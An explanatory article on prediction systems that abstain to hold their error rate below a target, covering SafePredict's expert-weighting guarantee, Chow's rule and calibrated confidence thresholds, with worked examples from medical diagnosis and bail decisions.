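# Keeping automated medical diagnosis and judicial prediction within a set error rate by refusing some cases

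## What it means for a prediction system to refuse

Medicine and the courts both use software that makes predictions, such as an image classifier that estimates whether a photographed mole is malignant, or a risk score that estimates whether a defendant will return for trial if released. This software normally gives an answer for every case, including those it is likely to get wrong. A system with a refusal option withholds some of its predictions so that the error rate among the rest stays at or below a limit the user chose beforehand. Someone then has to handle the withheld cases another way.

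Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey research on systems that can refuse cases in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. They give medical diagnostics as a field where a wrong prediction can have serious consequences and where doubtful cases might better go to a human expert. They also expect this approach to save time, since people need to step in for only a small number of cases. The time saved depends on how many cases the system refuses, which varies a great deal.

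The *base predictor* is the program that produces a prediction for every case. A *meta-algorithm* then releases or withholds each prediction, but never alters it. Withholding a prediction is a *refusal*, also called abstention, rejection or deferral. The *answered cases* are those whose predictions are released, and *coverage* is their share of all cases. A prediction is right if it matches the *label*, which is the true answer for the case, such as what the biopsy showed or whether the defendant returned to court. The *target error rate*, written ε, is the highest share of wrong predictions among answered cases that the user will accept.

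Suppose N cases arrive, the system answers A of them, and E of those answers are wrong. Coverage is A/N, the error rate is E/A, and the user wants E/A ≤ ε. Refused cases are not counted in the error rate because its denominator is A, not N.

Most of this vocabulary follows *SafePredict* (Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, 2017), which proposed a meta-algorithm of the same name. *SafePredict* calls a meta-algorithm *valid* if the error rate among answered cases does not settle above ε as the number of answered cases grows, and it uses "efficiency" to mean coverage. Validity applies only to the long run, so a valid system can exceed its target error rate over the first hundred answers.

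### A thousand patients

Suppose a program reads the scans of 1,000 patients and gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 10%. A meta-algorithm then withholds 200 of the predictions, including 70 of the wrong ones. Of the 800 patients who still get a prediction, 30 get a wrong one, so the error rate falls to 3.75% at a coverage of 80%. This would be low enough for a hospital that had set ε at 5%, but one that had set it at 2% would have to refuse more cases.

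| What the meta-algorithm does | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| Refuses 200 cases picked by lot | 800 | about 80 | about 10% | 80% |
| Refuses 200 cases that contain 70 errors | 800 | 30 | 3.75% | 80% |
| Refuses everyone | 0 | 0 | nothing to count | 0% |

Whether refusing 200 cases lowers the error rate depends on which cases the system refuses. Refusing 200 at random removes about 20 errors and 180 correct predictions, which leaves the error rate about the same. The refusals in the third row lower it because errors make up 35% of the refused cases but only 10% of all cases. Even so, 130 of the 200 withheld predictions were correct, and those patients lose a correct answer so that the other 70 avoid a wrong one.

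Hendrickx and colleagues give two reasons why errors might bunch together like this. In some regions, the available measurements do not separate the possible answers, as when two conditions look alike on a scan. Other cases are unlike anything in the program's training data. A meta-algorithm that can recognise either situation has a basis for choosing which cases to refuse.

The system in the bottom row of the table refuses everyone, so it makes no errors and meets any target error rate, but it is useless. Error rate alone is therefore a poor way to judge these systems. Kocak and colleagues build SafePredict around a "dummy" predictor that always refuses. In a revised text of the paper, they define validity so that a meta-algorithm can qualify even if it answers only a bounded number of cases, however many arrive.

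In one experiment, SafePredict refused almost every case. A neural network sorted 10,000 Reuters news items by topic, with a target error rate of 5%, and the researchers shuffled the meaning of the topic labels every 2,000 items to imitate a changing world. The network never got its errors down to 5%, so SafePredict answered only about 16 items, a coverage of less than 0.2%. The error rate on those answers was still well above 5%, because the guarantee applies to the long run and means little over 16 cases. Refusing almost always was the right behaviour with such a poor base predictor, but a hospital would get very little use from a system that answered so rarely.

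The error rate of a system that refuses cases can't be interpreted without its coverage. Researchers often plot the two against each other. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual plot, an error–reject curve, which shows how the error rate changes as the system refuses more cases. A user can choose a point on the curve by fixing either the coverage or the error rate. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) separates methods that fix the coverage and minimize the error from methods that fix the error and maximize the coverage. SafePredict starts from a fixed error rate, which suits a hospital that knows how many mistakes it will tolerate but does not yet know how many cases it will have to handle by other means.

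### Refusing a case and declining a request

A diagnostic system refuses a case by withholding its reading of a scan when that reading is too likely to be wrong. Chatbots have given the word "refusal" a second meaning. Developers train a chatbot not to explain how to make a poison because the answer could hurt someone, even though the chatbot may well be able to answer accurately.

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of language models, lists three grounds for abstention. A model should abstain if nobody could answer the question as it stands, if the model's confidence in its answer is too low, or if the question or the answer conflicts with human values such as safety and privacy. Only the first two grounds apply to diagnostic and judicial systems, which refuse because their confidence is low or, sometimes, because the file lacks a test result and nobody could answer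 the question yet.

This difference matters in practice because, as Wen and colleagues point out, a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a request is harmful. A rule that holds diagnostic errors at 5% therefore offers no protection against misuse, and a model's good behaviour on harmful requests doesn't show how often its diagnoses are wrong. Benchmarks already test the two kinds of refusal separately. *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (2024) lists SORRY-Bench, which covers harmful requests, separately from UnknownBench, which covers questions that a model lacks the knowledge to answer.

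### From character readers to SafePredict

The idea of letting a prediction system refuse cases began with machines that read print. C. K. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation in Pennsylvania on recognizing printed characters, which worn type and electrical noise can make hard to tell apart. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated this as a problem in statistical decision theory. Chow assigned a weight to each possible outcome (an error, a rejection or a correct reading) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. As an alternative, he looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate.

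Most later authors trace the idea of refusing to a second paper by Chow, from 1970, on the general trade-off between errors and rejections. Kocak and colleagues credit it with introducing the idea, although the 1957 paper already contains its essentials. Chow's rule is to refuse whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold, and he showed that no other rule gives a better trade-off.

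But the rule requires the true probabilities, which nobody knows. A hospital would need to know exactly how likely each disease is given each possible scan. Researchers after Chow either estimated the probabilities from data, which Kocak and colleagues say can be harder than the classification itself, or used the base predictor's confidence scores and refused the cases with low scores. Any guarantees for these methods usually assumed that the cases were *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, so past cases are a fair guide to the next.

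An earlier method from the same group at New York University relied on that assumption. *Reliable Machine Learning with Refusals* (Shasha, Kocak and Erkip, 2016), a set of slides for a talk, opens with an unnecessary medical operation as an example of a serious mistake. It then reports tests on seven public datasets, each with its own baseline error rate. Halving the error rate required refusing 6% to 32% of cases, depending on the dataset, and cutting it to a quarter required refusing 13% to 57%. These results make the invented hospital above, which gets its error down to a little over a third by refusing 20% of patients, plausible but no more than that, since none of the datasets came from a clinic. Cherrie Kwok, who wrote up a talk by Kocak on this earlier method for the university's Center for Data Science, said its practical use "still requires further investigation".

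SafePredict followed in 2017, and its journal version came out in 2021. Its novelty was to drop the assumption of exchangeability. The meta-algorithm tracks the base predictor's performance and answers more or less often accordingly. Kocak and colleagues prove its long-run guarantee without any assumption about where the cases come from. This is attractive for medicine, where a new scanner or a new disease can make last year's patients a bad guide to this year's.

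### Patients and courts in the SafePredict papers

Kocak and colleagues begin their paper by naming health care and judicial decision making among the uses for which people have built prediction algorithms. They say a little more about medicine, writing that when a diagnosis system refuses a case, the next step may be to collect more information about the patient or to ask a human expert to decide after a more thorough evaluation.

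Kocak and colleagues mention the courts in one clause and support it with two magazine articles, "The Law Machine" from *IEEE Spectrum* in 2013 and "How to Upgrade Judges with Machine Learning" from *MIT Technology Review* in 2017. They again list judicial decision making among applications where mistakes carry high risk in the slides for a talk, again without describing what a judge would do with a refusal.

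Their experiments involve no patients or court files. In one set of tests, they simulated the losses directly by having a random generator mark each of 50,000 imaginary predictions as right or wrong, at error rates they varied. The other tests used standard public datasets. The 2017 paper uses handwritten digits, and the revised text adds film reviews and Reuters news items. The *Supplementary Material* covers vehicle types picked up by sensors, forest types, letters of the alphabet, outcomes of the board game Connect-4, simulated gamma particles, and, closest to medicine, the sorting of RNA into coding and non-coding parts.

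The choice of data hardly matters to the mathematics, since the guarantee concerns only counts of right and wrong answers, but it matters a good deal to a clinic. The correct reading of every digit is already on file, so SafePredict can check the base predictor after every case, including refused ones. A hospital may wait months for the correct answer, or never get it. Kocak and colleagues also assign no loss to a refusal, and nobody in their experiments has to read the refused digits, whereas a refused patient still needs a diagnosis.

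### Where a refused case goes

A *data request* is a refusal that leads to more information on the same case. The patient has another blood test, or a nurse retakes a blurred photograph, and the base predictor runs again with the new data. The meta-algorithm may release the new prediction or refuse a second time. Suppose the 200 refused patients in the example have another scan, and the system then answers 120 of these cases and gets 6 wrong. The 200 extra scans raise coverage to 92%, with 36 errors in 920 answers, an error rate of 3.9%.

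In a *referral* the case passes to a human expert, who may not need new information but does need time. The expert's mistakes don't count towards the system's error rate, but they still affect patients. If radiologists read the 200 refused scans and get 10 wrong, 40 of the 1,000 patients end up with a wrong answer, against 100 before. If they get 70 wrong, as the software would have, the total is still 100 and the patients have gained nothing. The error rate among answered cases is 3.75% in both situations, so it doesn't show whether referral helps patients.

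A refusal may also simply mean a *return to the ordinary procedure*. A judge at a bail hearing has to make a decision with or without a risk score. If the system withholds the score, the judge decides from the file and the hearing, as judges did before there was any software. Unlike a referral, this does not send the case to a specialist or give it extra scrutiny. It seems the most natural reading of a refusal in court, given that SafePredict does not supply one. The same can happen in a clinic, where a doctor who sees every patient anyway, and consults the program only for a second opinion, carries on without it. A bound on the error rate among answered cases cannot show whether these judges and doctors decide better with no prediction than with a doubtful one.

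## How SafePredict holds the error rate without assumptions about the data

SafePredict's guarantee has to hold for any sequence of cases. An older field, prediction with expert advice, already had methods that work under this condition. Kocak and colleagues turned one of them into a rule for refusing cases.

### Weighting experts by their record

Suppose several experts each make a forecast every day, and a forecaster must choose which expert to follow before learning the outcome. Each expert then gets a *loss* between 0 and 1, where 0 means the forecast was right and 1 means it was wrong. The forecaster wants a total loss not much larger than the best expert's. The difference between the two totals is the *regret*.

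The obvious strategy, following whichever expert has the lowest total loss so far, can fail. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives a simple example. Two experts are wrong on alternate days, and because of a small difference in their losses on the first day, the current leader is always the one about to be wrong. The forecaster is then wrong almost every day, while each expert is wrong only about half the time.

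Exponential weighting, often called Hedge, avoids this problem by shifting between experts gradually. The forecaster gives each expert a weight and follows that expert with a probability equal to the weight. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss) and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The *learning rate* η controls how fast the weights react. If η is infinite, the forecaster follows the leader. With K experts, N rounds and a well-chosen η, the expected regret is at most √(N ln K / 2), even if an opponent picks the losses to make the regret as large as possible. For two experts and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 59.

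### The base predictor against a dummy

SafePredict runs this scheme with only two experts, the base predictor and a dummy that always refuses. The dummy never makes a mistake, so its loss would normally be zero and it would soon take all the weight. Kocak and colleagues therefore assign it a loss of ε in every round, so that the base predictor gains weight if its average loss is below ε and loses weight if it is above. The assigned loss is used only to set the weights, and a refusal still does not count as an error.

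Let w be the base predictor's weight, which is also the chance that SafePredict answers the next case. Each round has four steps:

1. The base predictor makes a prediction.
2. SafePredict releases it with probability w and otherwise refuses.
3. The label arrives and fixes the base predictor's loss, even if SafePredict refused the case.
4. SafePredict replaces w with

   w · exp(−η · loss) / [w · exp(−η · loss) + (1 − w) · exp(−η · ε)].

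Each round multiplies the odds of answering, w/(1 − w), by exp(η(ε − loss)).

With ε = 0.05, η = 1 and a starting weight w of 0.5, the odds start at 1. From there, a correct prediction multiplies the odds by about 1.05 and raises w to about 0.51, while an error multiplies them by about 0.39 and cuts w to about 0.28. It takes 19 correct predictions to make up for one error, so a base predictor that errs on exactly 5% of cases, the target rate, leaves the odds where they began.

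Since the factors multiply, the odds after n cases depend only on the total number of errors. They equal the starting odds times exp(η(εn − errors)). The table applies this formula to the first 100 cases.

| Errors in the first 100 cases | Odds of answering | Chance of answering the next case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.05 | 5% |

These swings are large because η = 1 is a high learning rate. With η = 0.1, the chance of answering would be 55% after three errors and 43% after eight.

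SafePredict needs weights because a simple cutoff on the past error rate can fail. Suppose a hospital answers whenever the base predictor's past error rate is at or below 5%, and refuses otherwise. Suppose also that the base predictor gets the first case wrong and then every twentieth case after that. The hospital answers the first case, refuses the next 19 while the error rate falls back to 5%, and then answers the twenty-first, which is the next error. Every released prediction is wrong, although the base predictor is wrong only 5% of the time. SafePredict with a small η would have almost the same chance of answering each of these cases, so the errors could not be concentrated among the answers.

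### What the validity theorem promises

SafePredict decides at random whether to answer each case, so its guarantee concerns expected numbers. Let A be the expected number of answers, the sum of the weights w over all cases, and let E be the expected number of errors among them. Validity means that either A stays bounded or the upper limit of E/A as A grows is at most ε.

Kocak and colleagues prove more than this, since they also bound the excess over the target at any point along the way. For any base predictor and any ε below one half, the right choice of η gives

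E/A ≤ ε + 2(1 − ε) · √(V · ln(1/d)) / A.

Here d is the dummy's starting weight, and V is the variance of the number of answers, which is the sum of w(1 − w) over all cases. V grows fastest when w is near one half and hardly at all when SafePredict is nearly certain to answer or to refuse. V can never exceed A, so the excess shrinks at least as fast as 1/√A.

With ε = 0.05, a starting weight of 0.5, 10,000 expected answers and V at its ceiling of 10,000, the excess is about 1.6 percentage points, so the expected error rate could be as high as 6.6%. V gets close to this ceiling only if SafePredict answers very rarely, in which case it needs an enormous number of cases to give 10,000 answers. If it answered each case with a probability of 99%, V would be 100 and the excess would be at most 0.16 percentage points.

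The theorem holds however bad the base predictor is, but it limits what an opponent may know when choosing the next case. The opponent may know all earlier cases, labels and predictions, and the probability with which SafePredict answered each case, but not whether it actually answered. This condition could fail in a clinic even though nobody there is trying to defeat the software. If doctors change whom they send for a scan after seeing a released prediction, later cases depend on which predictions SafePredict released, and the theorem does not cover that situation.

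### Why the standard regret bound was too weak

SafePredict is an instance of Hedge, so the standard regret bound applies with the dummy as the expert to beat, but this bound is too loose when SafePredict refuses many cases. It allows an excess error rate of √(N ln(1/d) / 2) / A, where N counts all cases, including refused ones, and A is the expected number of answers. If a million cases arrive and SafePredict is expected to answer 500 of them, the standard bound allows an excess of 118 percentage points, which is no limit because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The new bound allows about 7 points in the same case.

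The proof of the new bound is short. Kocak, in *Reliable Online Prediction with Refuse Option*, the slides for his thesis defence, reduces it to two facts about the *mix loss*, a tool that he and his colleagues took from de Rooij and colleagues. The mix loss is another way of averaging the losses of the base predictor and the dummy in a round:

m = −(1/η) · ln[w · exp(−η · loss) + (1 − w) · exp(−η · ε)].

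The first fact concerns its total, M. If L is the base predictor's total loss, then

exp(−ηM) = (1 − d) · exp(−ηL) + d · exp(−ηεN).

Both terms on the right are positive, so dropping the one with L leaves M ≤ εN + ln(1/d)/η. The total mix loss therefore exceeds the dummy's total of εN by at most the fixed amount ln(1/d)/η, however bad the base predictor is.

The second fact is that the gap between the mix loss and the ordinary expected loss, w · loss + (1 − w) · ε, is at most η(1 − ε)² · w(1 − w) in each round, so the total gap over all rounds is at most η(1 − ε)²V. This improves on the standard analysis, as set out by de Rooij and colleagues, which bounds the gap by η/8 in every round. The new bound is close to 0 in rounds where w is close to 0, so a long run of refusals adds very little to the total.

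The total expected loss is E for the answers plus ε(N − A) for the refusals. Combining the two facts gives

E + ε(N − A) ≤ εN + ln(1/d)/η + η(1 − ε)²V.

Subtracting ε(N − A) from both sides changes εN on the right to εA. Dividing by A then gives a bound on the error rate, and the best η makes the last two terms equal.

### Setting the learning rate

The best η depends on V, which nobody knows until the run ends. Kocak and colleagues handle this with the *doubling trick*. SafePredict starts with a low guess for V and keeps a running sum of w(1 − w). When the sum passes the guess, SafePredict doubles the guess, divides η by √2, and resets the sum to zero and w to its starting value.

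This multiplies the excess in the bound by √2/(√2 − 1), or about 3.4. The excess in the example rises from 1.6 points to 5.4, so with a target of 5% the theorem guarantees only that the error rate is at most 10.4% after 10,000 answers. With V at its maximum, reducing the excess to half a point would take about 1.2 million answers. A more refined method by Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz adjusts η in every round. By the formula that Kocak and colleagues quote for it, the excess in the same example would be about 4.3 points, but they use the doubling trick because it keeps their later proofs simple.

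### How many refusals a good base predictor needs

A system that refuses every case is valid, so the guarantee on errors needs to be paired with one on coverage. Kocak and colleagues prove that if the base predictor's long-run error rate is strictly below ε, and η shrinks more slowly than 1/N, the expected number of refusals is finite over an endless stream of cases. Once the gap between the allowance of εn errors and the base predictor's actual errors grows steadily, the odds of refusing shrink by a roughly constant factor with each case, so the sum of those odds is finite. They state that the same argument covers the version with the doubling trick but omit the details for lack of space.

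The number of refusals can be finite but still large. In one simulation, the base predictor had an error rate of 2.5% against a target of 5%, and SafePredict refused about 750 of 50,000 cases. When the base predictor's error rate was 4.5%, SafePredict refused about 20,400. Both base predictors met the target on their own, so none of these refusals was needed. SafePredict refused more cases with the second predictor because a small margin below the target takes a long time to show up in the odds.

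### Recovering after a change in the data

The odds depend on the base predictor's whole history, so a bad start can suppress its predictions long after they have become good. Kocak and colleagues illustrate this with a base predictor whose error rate is 3ε in the first half of a run and ε/2 in the second. With a target of 5% and 2,000 cases, it makes 150 errors in the first thousand, 100 more than the target allows. In the second thousand it makes 25, which is 25 fewer than the target allows, so the surplus falls to 75. It would need another 3,000 cases at the lower rate to return to even odds. A newly installed program that starts badly and is then repaired could be in this position.

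SafePredict addresses this with *weight shifting*. After each update, it moves a small fraction α of the dummy's weight to the base predictor, so the base predictor's weight w never falls below α. With η = 1 and α = 1/1,000, w in this example would return to 1/2 within about 280 good cases instead of 4,000.

The proof that this preserves validity treats the new rule as ordinary expert weighting over an enormous imaginary panel, with one member for every possible fixed schedule of when to answer and when to refuse. The member that always refuses takes the place of the dummy in the earlier proof. It starts with a slightly smaller weight than the dummy did, so ln(1/d) in the bound grows by about Nα. Validity still holds if α is of the order of 1/N, so the user needs a rough idea of how many cases will come. With α = 10/N, the excess in the example rises from 1.6 points to 6.2, before adding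 the effect of the doubling trick.

Weight shifting helps when the base predictor improves, but not when it gets worse. Suppose the target error rate is 5% and the base predictor is wrong on 2.5% of its first 10,000 patients, which leaves it 250 errors below its allowance. A new scanner then raises its error rate to 25%. Each patient now uses up an average of 0.2 of those 250 errors, so without a restart it takes about 1,250 patients before SafePredict is as likely to refuse as to answer. For most of that time it releases nearly every prediction, and one in four is wrong. The base predictor's error rate over all 11,250 patients is still 5%, so the change doesn't show in the long-run average.

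The general form of the method allows a ceiling on w as well as a floor, which would help here, and the validity bound doesn't depend on the ceiling. With η = 1, a ceiling of 0.999 would bring the odds back to even after about 35 of the new scanner's patients. Kocak and colleagues set the ceiling at 1, which gives the highest coverage. A hospital might well prefer to refuse one good prediction in a thousand if that let it react faster.

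### Simulated runs

To test the method, Kocak and colleagues simulated twelve sequences of 50,000 predictions with a target error rate of 5%. The error rate of the predictions was constant in some sequences, and in others it switched between a low and a high value 5 or 10 times. They compared the method with an "oracle" that is given the true error rate at every moment and answers only while that rate is at or below the target. The table gives seven of the sequences, with error rates converted to percentages. "Shifting" means weight shifting with α = 10/N.

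| Base predictor's error rate | Switches | Oracle's coverage | Coverage without shifting | Coverage with shifting | Error rate without shifting | Error rate with shifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 4.5% | 0 | 100% | 59.2% | 97.5% | 4.5% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| 25% | 0 | 0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 24.6% | 14.5% |
| 2.5% and 25% | 5 | 50% | 15.5% | 50.6% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
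| 4.5% and 10% | 5 | 50% | 12.1% | 48.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 4.5% and 25% | 10 | 54.5% | 5.3% | 35.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |

Weight shifting makes a large difference when the error rate switches. In the fifth row it more than triples coverage, to about the oracle's level, and the error rate falls. With ten switches, SafePredict has less time to adjust, and its coverage stays well below the oracle's. In every sequence where the base predictor met the target for long stretches, the error rate among answered cases stayed below 5.35%, which is far better than the theorem guarantees.

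The runs with a constantly poor base predictor missed the target by much more. At a base error rate of 10%, SafePredict with shifting answered about 1,350 cases and got about 100 wrong, when the target allowed 68. At 25%, it answered too few cases for its error rate to mean much, but the error rate without shifting was nearly five times the target. These results are consistent with the theorem, because its bound is very loose at such low coverage. A hospital could therefore install a provably valid system and still give 1,350 patients readings with an error rate about 50% above the agreed rate.

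### The same chance for every patient

In the second row of the table, SafePredict without shifting refused 41% of the cases, and the error rate among the rest was still 4.5%. The refusals removed no more errors than random refusals would have, because the update rule uses only past losses. If w is 0.9 when two patients arrive, one with a textbook mole and the other with a blurred photograph, each has a 10% chance of being refused. Kocak and colleagues write in their slides that SafePredict "only infers when it is safe to predict". It can stop answering during a month with many errors, but it can't pick out the cases likely to be wrong in a month with few.

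Other methods built on expert weighting do look at the current case. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020) describes one for questions with two possible answers and a panel of experts. If the experts behind the answer with more weight hold a share p of the total, the method abstains with probability 2(1 − p). It always answers when the panel is unanimous, has a 40% chance of abstaining when the weight is split 80 to 20, and always abstains when the weight is split evenly. The method requires several experts whose disagreements are informative, whereas SafePredict needs only one base predictor and its record.

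This is a serious weakness for a hospital that uses SafePredict alone. The program in the earlier example misread 10% of scans, so with a 5% target, SafePredict would end up refusing almost every patient. Refusing the right 200 of the 1,000 patients brought the error rate down to 3.75%, but SafePredict needs another method to choose those 200.

### Adding a confidence threshold

Kocak and colleagues use a confidence threshold to make that choice. The combined system takes the base predictor's prediction and discards it if its confidence score is below the threshold. SafePredict then decides whether to release each remaining prediction, and it updates its weight only on these cases. It rarely refuses any of them as long as the threshold keeps their error rate below ε, but it starts refusing if the error rate rises above ε. In the hospital example, nearly all of the 800 patients would get their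 predictions as long as the 3.75% error rate held.

Kocak and colleagues tested this on 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a target error rate of 8%. The base predictor was a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, retrained after every 100 images. At image 5,000, they randomly permuted the labels, so an image of a 3 might count as a 7 from then on. They compared the threshold alone, SafePredict alone and the two together.

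The threshold alone did well until the labels changed, then exceeded the target error rate, because a threshold chosen on earlier images is reliable only if later ones are similar. SafePredict alone also made more errors when the labels changed, but it then brought its error rate back towards the target. It answered fewer cases, however. Before the change, the combination answered almost as many cases as the threshold alone. Afterwards it kept to the target but refused many more cases.

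Those extra refusals of predictions that passed the threshold are a useful warning that the confidence scores have probably stopped meaning what they used to. When SafePredict refuses more than half of the last 100 predictions that reach it, the "amnesic" variant discards all earlier data and rebuilds both the base predictor and the threshold from the most recent images. This variant, together with weight shifting, had the highest coverage of the versions that kept to the target error rate.

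The revised paper repeats the comparison with neural networks, on digits and film reviews as well as the news items described earlier. Kocak and colleagues again found that the threshold alone let the error rate exceed the target, and judged the amnesic combination the best overall.

These changes are harsher than any likely in a hospital, where installing a new scanner, for example, wouldn't swap all the disease labels at once. Harsh changes are also easier to detect, so these experiments don't show how quickly the system would detect an error rate that drifts from 4% to 7% over a year. Amnesic resetting assumes that the operator can train a useful base predictor on the last 100 or 200 cases, which works for digits but seems doubtful for rare diseases.

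*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) builds the threshold into the expert weighting. Its method, ExAUL, treats 1,000 possible thresholds as the experts and learns which to use while a language model answers questions. ExAUL chooses cases by confidence and still has a guarantee without exchangeability. It also allows a stronger opponent than SafePredict does, who sees which earlier questions the system refused. But the guarantee is loose. Over 10,000 questions with no refusals, it allows the error rate to exceed the target by about 13 percentage points at 95% confidence. The limit on the error rate also weakens as coverage falls, much like the standard regret bound that Kocak and colleagues had to replace.

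In tests with the language model GPT-5.4, Lee and colleagues mixed questions from an easier and a harder set in streams of 60,000 and aimed for an error rate of 10%. The error rate was 7.0% when a fifth of the questions came from the harder set and 13.8% when four fifths did. When they switched from general knowledge to medical examination questions, the error rate stayed close to the target and the system refused more often. So a method that looks at each case can also miss its target over tens of thousands of answers.

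### Refusal by chance

SafePredict decides each refusal with a random draw, so of two consecutive patients with identical scans, one could get a prediction while the other is told to wait. The draw can't simply be removed, because without it SafePredict could fail like the fixed rule that released only wrong predictions. The draw matters less as the weight approaches 0 or 1, and a base predictor whose error rate stays well below the target soon has almost all its predictions released. But weight shifting leaves a small chance of releasing a prediction even in the worst periods, so a patient occasionally receives one from a base predictor that SafePredict otherwise treats as unfit to use.

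The random draw also makes the error rate harder for a hospital to check. The theorem bounds expected errors divided by expected answers, and the rate in a single run can be higher or lower by chance. The difference is small over thousands of answers, but a clinic that sees 20 such cases a month could wait years before it could tell from its own records whether the system was meeting its target. A doctor who asks why the software withheld a patient's result would be told about the program's past errors and a random number, but nothing about the patient. A judge who asked the same about a defendant would find that answer harder to accept.

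## Choosing which cases to refuse

SafePredict uses only past errors, so it can't distinguish the blurred photograph from the textbook mole. Other methods use information about the case itself. Most compare a confidence score with a threshold, and they differ in how the threshold is chosen and what can be guaranteed about the cases above it.

### Chow's rule

Kocak and colleagues state Chow's rule with a single number, κ, the harm of a refusal relative to the harm of an error. If a hospital thinks one wrong diagnosis is as bad as ten unnecessary referrals, κ is 0.1. Suppose a patient's most likely diagnosis has probability p. Releasing it has an expected harm of 1 − p, the chance of an error, and refusing has a harm of κ. The hospital should therefore refuse whenever 1 − p is greater than κ, which here means whenever p is below 90%.

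For a yes-or-no question such as whether a mole is malignant, this means refusing when the probability of malignancy is between 10% and 90%. The hospital doesn't need the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of κ = 0.2, where it is enough to know that the probability is above 80%, because the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%.

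κ is easy to confuse with the target error rate ε, but κ limits the chance of an error on every answered case, while ε limits only the average. Suppose 500 patients each have a 1% chance of a wrong reading and another 500 each have a 9% chance. With κ at 5%, Chow's rule refuses the second group, and the error rate is 1% at a coverage of 50%. With ε at 5%, the hospital could answer everyone, because the average is exactly 5%. A hospital that only wants to limit its error rate would refuse 500 patients for nothing by setting κ to that limit.

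The larger difficulty is that a hospital can only estimate the probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

*Classification with Refusals*, a code notebook from the SafePredict group, shows how much the probability estimates matter. A random forest misclassified 3.6% of a test set of handwritten digits, and the target error rate was 1%. The notebook corrects the forest's probabilities in two standard ways, then refuses every digit whose most likely reading has a probability below 99%. Platt's method, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, led to refusals on 96.2% of the digits and no errors on the rest. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, led to refusals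 on 33.3% and an error rate of 0.05%. Both results are far more cautious than the target requires, partly because the rule limits the error on each digit separately. The difference between the two refusal rates comes entirely from the choice of correction.

### Setting a threshold on labelled cases

A hospital doesn't need to estimate probabilities if it has a score that ranks cases well. It can set aside a calibration set of labelled cases and look for a threshold above which few predictions are wrong. If it makes the simplest choice, the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate in the calibration set at or below ε, the error rate on new patients could easily be higher, because that threshold was selected partly for happening to do well on the calibration patients.

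Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allow for this with an upper confidence bound. The user chooses a target error rate and a small failure probability δ. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence score.
2. Take the score of the middle case as a trial threshold, and count the answered cases A and the errors E among them.
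3. Calculate the upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower threshold, which answers more cases. Otherwise try a higher one. Repeat, halving the range each time.

The bound is the value of b that solves

Σ C(A, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(A − j) = δ, summed over j = 0, 1, …, E,

where C(A, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from A. The left side is the chance of seeing E or fewer errors in A answers if the true error rate is b. At any true error rate above b, so few errors would be even less likely than δ.

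Suppose the hospital's 1,000 patients are its calibration cases. It answers 800 and gets 30 wrong, an error rate of 3.75%. With δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 5.1%, so this threshold narrowly fails a 5% target. It would pass with 29 errors. With only 80 answered cases and 3 errors, the error rate would be the same, but the bound would be 9.4%.

Trying several thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck, so Geifman and El-Yaniv divide δ by the number of steps in the search, which is ten for 1,000 calibration cases. With 800 cases answered, the bound for 30 errors rises to about 5.8%, and a threshold now passes only with 24 errors or fewer. This exact calculation is much tighter than the usual approximations. In the same situation, a general formula in the slides of Kocak and colleagues, for a threshold chosen without a safety margin, allows the error rate to exceed the target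 by up to 8.8 percentage points.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a search that tests every threshold at the full δ instead of dividing δ among them. It starts from a strict threshold and lowers it until the upper bound on the error rate first exceeds the target. Because the search stops there, it can choose a threshold that is too low only if it passes the first such threshold by mistake, which has a probability of at most δ. The starting threshold must leave enough answered cases. With fewer than 59, the bound stays above 5% at 95% confidence even if every answer is correct.

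Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, using about 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing. The network misclassified 6.5% of images when it answered all of them. With a target error rate of 5%, it answered 96.0% of the test images and misclassified 4.9% of those. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% and misclassified 0.92% of those. They set δ to 0.001, so at most one calibration set in a thousand should give a threshold that misses the target. A hospital that drew such a set would keep missing its target until it recalibrated.

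The bound holds for any score, but a poor score leads to more refusals. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the network's highest output probability with a score that measures how much its output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random. On CIFAR-10, the two scores worked equally well. On the larger ImageNet collection, at a coverage of 60%, the error rate was about 10% with the highest output probability and more than 20% with the variation score.

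Medical datasets are usually smaller. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested this kind of threshold on photographs of skin lesions and on tissue slides from lymph nodes. As they refused more cases, the accuracy they could guarantee rose at first, then fell because too few cases remained to support a tight bound. On the tissue slides, they could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

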